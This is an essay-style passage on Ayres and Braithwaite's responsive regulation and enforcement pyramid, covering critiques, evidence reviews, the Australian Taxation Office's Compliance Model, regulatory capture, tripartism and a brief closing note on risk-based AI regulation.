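The idea came from Braithwaite's work with Grabosky on 96 Australian regulatory agencies. They grouped the agencies statistically by how they enforced the law, and found a cluster that had enormous powers but was very gentle in practice. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold. Other regulators could shut down insurers, stop production on oil rigs, or keep a new drug off the market after a company had spent a fortune developing it. The core members of the cluster never or hardly ever used these powers, and rarely prosecuted anyone. Observers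 described the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that they could not tell from the data which of the 96 agencies were most effective, and they call the pattern a basis for "theoretical speculation". It could also have other explanations. Banks and insurers are few, large and easy to watch, so their regulators might be able to rely on quiet conversation whatever their powers. An agency may also leave a power unused because it is too drastic. The Broadcasting Tribunal belonged to the cluster because it could revoke licences, but the book itself uses taking a television station off the air as an example of a threat nobody believes. In 1987 the tribunal's chairman publicly called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation, although it kept large powers in other areas.

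Firms' beliefs about an agency's powers may matter more than the powers themselves. In Keith Hawkins's 1984 study, British water pollution inspectors could expect only tiny fines from the courts, so they talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as though compliance was inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this bluff would last long in the United States, where firms are quicker to sue.

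A big gun is hard to reconcile with minimal sufficiency, the principle that people are most likely to accept a rule as their own when they comply under the least noticeable control that works. The principle comes from psychological experiments, many of them with children and college students, in which people who thought they had behaved well because of a reward or punishment were less likely to adopt the value behind the behaviour. This implies that an agency should climb the pyramid only as far as it must. But it might also imply that a regulator with the power to close a business will never get sincere commitment from the owner.

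Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the threat can stay in the background. Their imaginary taxpayer, Smith, thinks of a way to cheat, then of trouble with the tax office, and then remembers that he is an honest person. He never calculates the odds of getting caught. They also imagine a boss who gives an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. Both know that the boss could fire the employee for stealing the money, but the employee feels trusted as long as the boss doesn't mention it.

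This is plausible for people who already think of themselves as honest. But it depends on whether inspectors can keep the threat unobtrusive, and the Dutch food inspectors in Mascini and van Wijk's research came across as more coercive than they intended. Baldwin and Black also warn that a constant threat from the top can make voluntary compliance at the bottom impossible. Experiments with students cannot settle how a company responds to a regulator that could close it.

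*Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) combines minimal punishment with Fisse's principle that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it, including auditors and ratings agencies. Braithwaite has also added a pyramid of supports, which starts from what a firm does well and rises from informal praise to grants and prizes. With it, regulators can offer something to firms that already comply, which the original pyramid mostly leaves alone.

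### Objections to the design

Some harms are too serious for a regulator to start at the base of the pyramid. If a chemical plant might explode, a friendly talk followed by a letter is the wrong response, and Baldwin and Black say that the agency may have to go straight to the upper levels. They note a reply from Kristina Murphy's work on the Australian tax office that persuasion should still come first where possible, because firms that feel fairly treated are more willing to comply. That doesn't help when a delay could kill people. A better reply is that starting at the base is only a presumption, which a serious enough danger can override. Inspectors can also treat stopping the danger and punishing the firm as separate decisions, closing the plant immediately while still treating its managers as people who want to run it safely.

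In *Securing Compliance* (2004), Karen Yeung objects to the pyramid on grounds of fairness. As Baldwin and Black summarise her argument, the pyramid ties the regulator's response to how cooperative the firm is, when it should depend on how serious the offence was. A firm that causes widespread harm and apologises may receive a light penalty, while one that commits a small breach and argues about it may receive a severe one. Two firms that commit the same offence can therefore be treated very differently.

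Ayres and Braithwaite offer a partial answer, which is that the law should limit the maximum penalty and the offences that can attract it, and firms should be able to appeal to independent courts. Their example of the five offences also assumes that a penalty should fit the offence. These limits would protect a stubborn firm that committed a minor breach, but they set no minimum penalty for a cooperative firm that did great harm. Guidelines could set one and make inspectors more consistent. Baldwin and Black accept this up to a point, but warn that detailed guidelines could burden the agency with procedure and hide important policy choices from voters. An agency can't reward cooperation without some unequal treatment, so the disagreement is about how much inequality better compliance would justify.

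Baldwin and Black object that the pyramid covers too little of a regulator's job. They want agencies to respond to five things besides a firm's compliance: its attitudes and culture, the institutions around the agency, the different logics of the tools in use, the agency's own performance, and changes in any of these. Their example is English sea fishing, where boats land fish all along the coast and inspectors see only a small fraction of them. The National Audit Office concluded in 2003 that the number of undetected offences was "impossible to determine", and the pyramid is of little use against offences nobody has detected. Several bodies may also share enforcement, as the environment department, local councils and the police do with illegal dumping. A firm that hears different things from each of them may not notice that anyone is escalating.

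Baldwin and Black are right about detection, but this is a reason to add to the pyramid rather than drop it, and they present their own framework as a way to coordinate existing approaches. The framework consists largely of questions for the agency to ask itself. They acknowledge that it may look too eclectic and too demanding to use in practice, and that it offers no guidance on whether to prefer pyramids to the alternatives. Braithwaite has also moved partway towards critics who want agencies to distinguish between types of firm. In his later version, regulators still open with negotiation, but then use dialogue with the virtuous, deterrence with the calculating, and incapacitation with the incompetent or irrational.

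### What reviews of the evidence found

The broadest quantitative evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a review of formal legal measures against corporate crime. The review combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and sorted them into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and multiple treatments. Among the single treatments, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study and the measure of effect. Multiple treatments had a consistent, significant effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues concluded that a mix of interventions would probably work best, and compared this to responsive regulation.

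The details are less stable than this suggests. Two years earlier, in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues) could calculate an average effect for only 19 of 40 categories of treatment, and most of those effects were not significant. Regulatory policy had a consistent effect on individuals but not on companies. Less rigorous studies were also more likely to find that a treatment worked, which is a reason to doubt the literature as a whole.

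In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), the team later used its own data to argue that meta-analysis is problematic in a field that defines its subject so loosely. In an evidence map, 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on development, rates confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review as "low".

Even if the 2016 result is correct, it supports only part of the pyramid. It suggests that agencies should have several tools, which fits the argument against relying on one drastic penalty. But an agency that fined, inspected and educated every firm at once would also be using multiple treatments. The result therefore can't show that persuasion should come first, that agencies should escalate in steps, or that a severe penalty at the top makes the lower steps work better. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016)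 called the review's conclusions credible within the "considerable limitations" of the data, and left how to combine punishment and persuasion to future research.

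## Use at the Australian Taxation Office and elsewhere

The Australian Taxation Office adopted responsive regulation in 1998, first for small building firms and later for all its work. It needed to repair a poor reputation. Robert Whait, who interviewed 12 people close to the change for an article in the eJournal of Tax Research (2012), traces that reputation to the 1970s and early 1980s, when rich Australians could treat tax as almost optional. The courts read tax law literally and usually sided with them. Auditors pursued ordinary taxpayers instead, because their mistakes were easy to find. One former official remembered the office spending about $70 on an adjustment worth $2.

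In November 1996 the commissioner of taxation set up a Cash Economy Task Force, with members from business, community groups and government, to advise on cash income that firms leave out of their books. Research for the task force found that many Australians saw nothing wrong with this. One member told Whait that the office should treat someone who keeps poor records differently from someone who deliberately breaks the law. Valerie Braithwaite, a researcher at the Australian National University, introduced the members to an approach that would do so, which combined the enforcement pyramid with her work on people's attitudes to regulators. The task force presented it as the Compliance Model in its second report, in April 1998.

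### How the Compliance Model works

Tax officers first consider the taxpayer's business, industry, sociological, economic and psychological circumstances. When the office profiled the building trade, it counted 239,475 businesses, nearly half of them sole traders. Weekend work was usually paid in cash, many builders read poorly, and wives often kept the books. A standard official letter was unlikely to achieve much with these builders, so officials also gave talks at trade association meetings.

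Valerie Braithwaite calls the attitudes motivational postures. People use them to signal how much distance they want from the authority. Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe four postures in *An Evolving Compliance Model for Tax Enforcement*, and the model's diagram sets these beside the enforcement steps. Braithwaite and Job rename two of them in *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model* and add a fifth, game playing.

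| Posture | Attitude to the tax system | Step beside it on the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (at first "accommodation") | Believes in paying tax and manages it conscientiously | Education and help with records |
| Capitulation (at first "capture") | Goes along with the system and expects leniency after owning up to a mistake | Short reviews of recent records |
| Resistance | Sees the office as oppressive, but wants its respect | Audit, with or without a penalty |
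| Disengagement | Has given up on the system and thinks the office can do little harm | Prosecution |
| Game playing | Keeps to the letter of the law while getting round its purpose | None |

The early name "capture" has nothing to do with the capture of a regulator.

The last column describes how conflict tends to grow: harsher measures push people further away, which makes the next measure more expensive to enforce. Officers are still supposed to try cooperation first whatever the taxpayer's posture, and one person can show several postures in a short time. It does help to know whether someone is resisting or has disengaged. In earlier research on nursing homes, resistant managers were more likely to comply later, while disengaged managers stayed non-compliant. Braithwaite and Job think that when people have cut themselves off entirely, the authority can only make non-compliance impossible,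 for example by collecting the tax before they receive the money.

Suppose a plumber doesn't declare his weekend cash jobs. The office first reaches him through his trade association, with a talk and advice on keeping records, which he ignores. An officer then visits for a "real-time review", which usually covers only the last three months. The officer finds that some jobs are missing, shows him how to record them, and invites him to correct his earlier returns. If he does, the office can reduce the penalty, and he is back at the base of the pyramid. If he refuses, he faces penalties and an audit, which can take months or years. He also faces prosecution if he has deliberately hidden a lot of income.

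A taxpayer might correct his returns but still not pay. For late payment, Braithwaite and Job suggest a notice, then a warning letter, interest, a penalty, and perhaps a deduction from a rebate. He should know these steps in advance so that he can see what further delay will cost. The interest has cost taxpayers more since July 2025, when they lost the right to claim it as a tax deduction.

With large companies, the main problem is legal avoidance rather than hidden income. The office worked out that a handful of advisers promoted the most damaging schemes, so it kept auditing their repeat clients until those clients became more cautious. According to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, some companies rang to say they were changing advisers and wanted to come off the list.

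### What the evaluations found

The building project had about 200 staff at its peak. After 20 months the office moved many of them to prepare for a new goods and services tax, before anyone could measure long-term effects. In *Organisational Capacity for Responsive Regulation*, Shover, Job and Carroll (2001) therefore focused on whether the office could run the model at all. They published their study through a research centre that the university and the tax office had set up together.

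They interviewed 15 managers and employees and then 26 field staff, and emailed a survey to 260 people who had worked on the project, of whom 84 replied. They also interviewed the owners of 27 building firms. At most 5 per cent of the firms they contacted agreed to take part, and those were probably the ones with little to hide.

Senior managers supported the model and paid for training, but many field staff felt the office had imposed it on them. Shover and colleagues note the irony of ordering staff to adopt a model based on consultation. Among staff who began without strong opinions, 54 per cent became more favourable with experience. Several disliked the aggression of audits and preferred the shorter reviews. Yet 72 per cent of those surveyed thought fear of penalties did more than conscience to make people pay, and staff worried that the office would prosecute too rarely. Some said the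 model was "what we've been doing all along", which makes it doubtful that they had changed how they worked.

Few of the owners had heard of the model, but many spoke well of their recent dealings with the office. One said that auditors had treated him "like a common criminal" about ten years earlier, and that his attitude had since changed completely. When the interviewer asked whether getting older had anything to do with the change, he said it "most certainly" did.

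In its own evaluation, the office cited higher reported income among builders and better survey results as evidence of success. Shover and colleagues reject this evidence because the economy was growing and tax revenue had been rising for years. The office's records also contained inconsistent counts of the reviews. One employee complained that when the office introduced any new policy, "it doesn't pilot it, it doesn't test it, it goes for it". The office could have run a trial by starting in some regions before others.

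A later exercise shows that a friendly approach can backfire. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) describes Vivienne Waller's research on visits to used-car dealers, which were meant to check registration details and build a working relationship. The dealers didn't believe this, because the government already had the details. Officers were unsure whether they should also look for signs of cheating, and the office did act on suspicions that the visits raised. Dealers who had believed the stated purpose would then have good reason to distrust the next visit.

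The most impressive figures come from a programme for very wealthy people, which began in 1996. Private companies under their control had paid 17 per cent less tax than other companies in 1994 and 12 per cent less in 1995, but paid 23 per cent more in 1996 and 20 per cent more in 1997. Braithwaite and Braithwaite say only that the programme "may have had modest success". They are right to be cautious, because the office picked people who were paying very little tax, so some increase was likely anyway. The programme also made each person report on all the companies and trusts they controlled, which made it harder to give inconsistent accounts in different returns. This improved detection, and it might work just as well for an agency that punished first.

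In 2007 the Australian Taxation Office adopted a standard method for evaluating its compliance work. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reviewed the method in 2014 in *Compliance Effectiveness Methodology* and thought it sound but poorly applied. The tax office had used it on 80 compliance risks. Of the 50 evaluations with a recorded conclusion, 46 were positive. ANAO examined 16 evaluations closely and found that only nine had reached defensible conclusions. None of the 16 had used a randomised trial or a similar method to separate the tax office's influence from other causes.

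This was an audit of how the office measures its results, so it doesn't show whether the Compliance Model works. No controlled estimate of the whole model's effect on tax compliance appears to exist. Tax agencies in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor-Leste and Pennsylvania had nevertheless adopted versions of the model by 2007.

### Unclear law and willing taxpayers

An officer can move up the pyramid fairly only if it is clear who has broken the law. Burton (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and the Uncertainty of Tax Law*, argues that tax law is often too unclear for this, because its wording and its purpose can support different answers. If the Tax Office treats its own reading as correct, it becomes the judge in its own case and may punish a company for disagreeing. Burton also suspects that companies will accept the benefits of a cooperative relationship while exploiting grey areas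 elsewhere.

Valerie Braithwaite argues that responsive regulation allows discussion of what the law means and why it exists. Such discussion may prevent some disputes, but it can't settle the rest as a court can. The office could bring test cases to clarify the law without treating the company as an offender. Burton's objection matters much less for the plumber, who presumably knows he owes tax on his weekend jobs.

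Other people want to comply and can't. Vitale, Castelyn and colleagues (2024) studied three cases from clinics for taxpayers who can't afford professional help, and summarise them on the tax policy website Austaxpolicy. A businessman who had become disabled withdrew retirement savings to pay medical costs, and the withdrawal triggered a student loan repayment. The office refused without explanation to defer it, then agreed when the clinic objected and sent the same information again. Officials left messages asking a former company director to call back, then refused to speak to her because the company no longer existed. An elderly widow considered bankruptcy over a tax bill that fell substantially once the clinic corrected her return.

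Vitale and colleagues conclude that the office treated all three as disengaged from the beginning. The businessman had also forgotten to give the office his new address. Clinics see the cases that have gone wrong, so these three can't show how common the problem is. But they do show a weakness in the method, since an agency may mistake confusion or illness for refusal and escalate. Braithwaite and Job had noticed part of the cause in 2003, when they wrote that taxpayers often can't reach the official who advised them last time.

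Automated selection can have a similar effect on people who have done nothing wrong. The office writes to employees whose deductions look high for their occupation, and reported that claims fell by an average of 15 per cent after one of these letters. It counts this as a success, but a task force member conceded to Whait that some recipients may have been claiming the right amount and claimed less only because the letter frightened them.

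### Capture and the agency that never escalates

An agency can also stay at the base of the pyramid however badly a firm behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite attribute much of this to capture, which is encouraged by the same conditions as cooperation. In Braithwaite and Grabosky's study of 96 agencies, those that regulated a few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited from the industry were more likely to be cooperative. Repeated contact builds trust, but it also lets an inspector and a manager gradually find out whether the other is open to a corrupt deal. Agencies usually respond by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, and both make cooperation harder.

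Ayres and Braithwaite add capture to Scholz's pollution game with a number, α, which is the weight the agency gives to the firm's payoff:

captured payoff = α × (firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (agency's original payoff)

They don't work through an example, but Scholz's figures can supply one if $1 million of the firm's money counts as much as 25 tons of pollution. If the firm evades, turning strict would remove another 25 tons but cost the firm another $2 million, which counts as 50 tons. The agency will retaliate only if 25(1 − α) is greater than 50α, so once α passes one third, the firm can evade without retaliation.

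A little sympathy for the firm can be useful, though, because an uncaptured agency is tempted to demand the expensive scrubber from a firm that has already cooperated. This would also remove another 25 tons and cost the firm another $2 million, so the temptation disappears at the same point, when α passes one third. Ayres and Braithwaite call capture that turns a fight into cooperation in this way "efficient capture". In this example, however, the agency can't become fair to honest firms without also becoming soft on cheats. They propose training inspectors to think it wrong to betray a cooperative firm or to let a dishonest one get away with cheating.

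Ayres and Braithwaite also propose tripartism, which gives a public interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiation, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, an elected union safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit, and be able to prosecute if the inspector wouldn't. The firm would then have to win over the union as well as the agency. If there were several such groups, and each cost as much to win over as the agency, the firm's total cost would multiply while its gain from cheating stayed the same. Members could also vote out a leader who had sold out, or start a rival group.

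The danger is that the group will attack firms that are cooperating. In a 1991 study of workplace safety in 34 American states, Scholz found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. They expect a group to become more reasonable once it has real power, because a group that is usually shut out will take any victory it can get. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their whole case for tripartism is "purely theoretical".

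The group also needs money and expert advice, and Burton complains that the book barely mentions how much. Tax is particularly difficult because governments create taxes for their own needs, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite assume that most business regulation is backed by a group that pushed for it. Giving outsiders a company's full tax file would also raise confidentiality problems.

Before a royal commission in 2018, Australia's securities regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, usually negotiated with banks and other financial companies and seldom escalated to court action. The inquiry, led by Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, heard that such companies had charged customers for advice they never received. In his final report, in February 2019, Hayne criticised the regulator for starting by asking how to resolve a matter by agreement. He recommended that it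 first ask whether a court should decide the consequences. The regulator had already adopted "Why not litigate?" as its policy after his interim report.

A captured agency would behave this way, but so would one that feared losing in court or disliked conflict. The new policy made the upper steps of the pyramid more credible, but it risked giving firms less reason to report their own mistakes. The policy didn't last long. In 2021 the government asked the regulator to support economic recovery, and under a new chair it dropped the slogan. In 2024 a Senate committee concluded that the regulator was still failing and recommended splitting it up. Under tripartism, a consumer group could have sued the banks without waiting for the regulator to change its mind.

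### AI regulation

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) suggests that AI regulation should pay more attention to responsiveness. The European Union's AI Act mainly sorts systems by what people use them for. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, requires checks before high-risk systems go on sale, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone. Fry objects that nobody can calculate the probability of some harms, and that official definitions of risk tend to overlook marginalised groups. A responsive regulator would also consider how a developer behaves, for example whether it reports a malfunction and fixes it. If the conditions that Braithwaite and Job set for tax apply here, the regulator and the developer must deal with each other repeatedly, and developers must broadly accept that the rules are morally justified. A company that keeps releasing new systems would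 easily meet the first condition, but the second is less certain while governments still disagree about what the rules should be.
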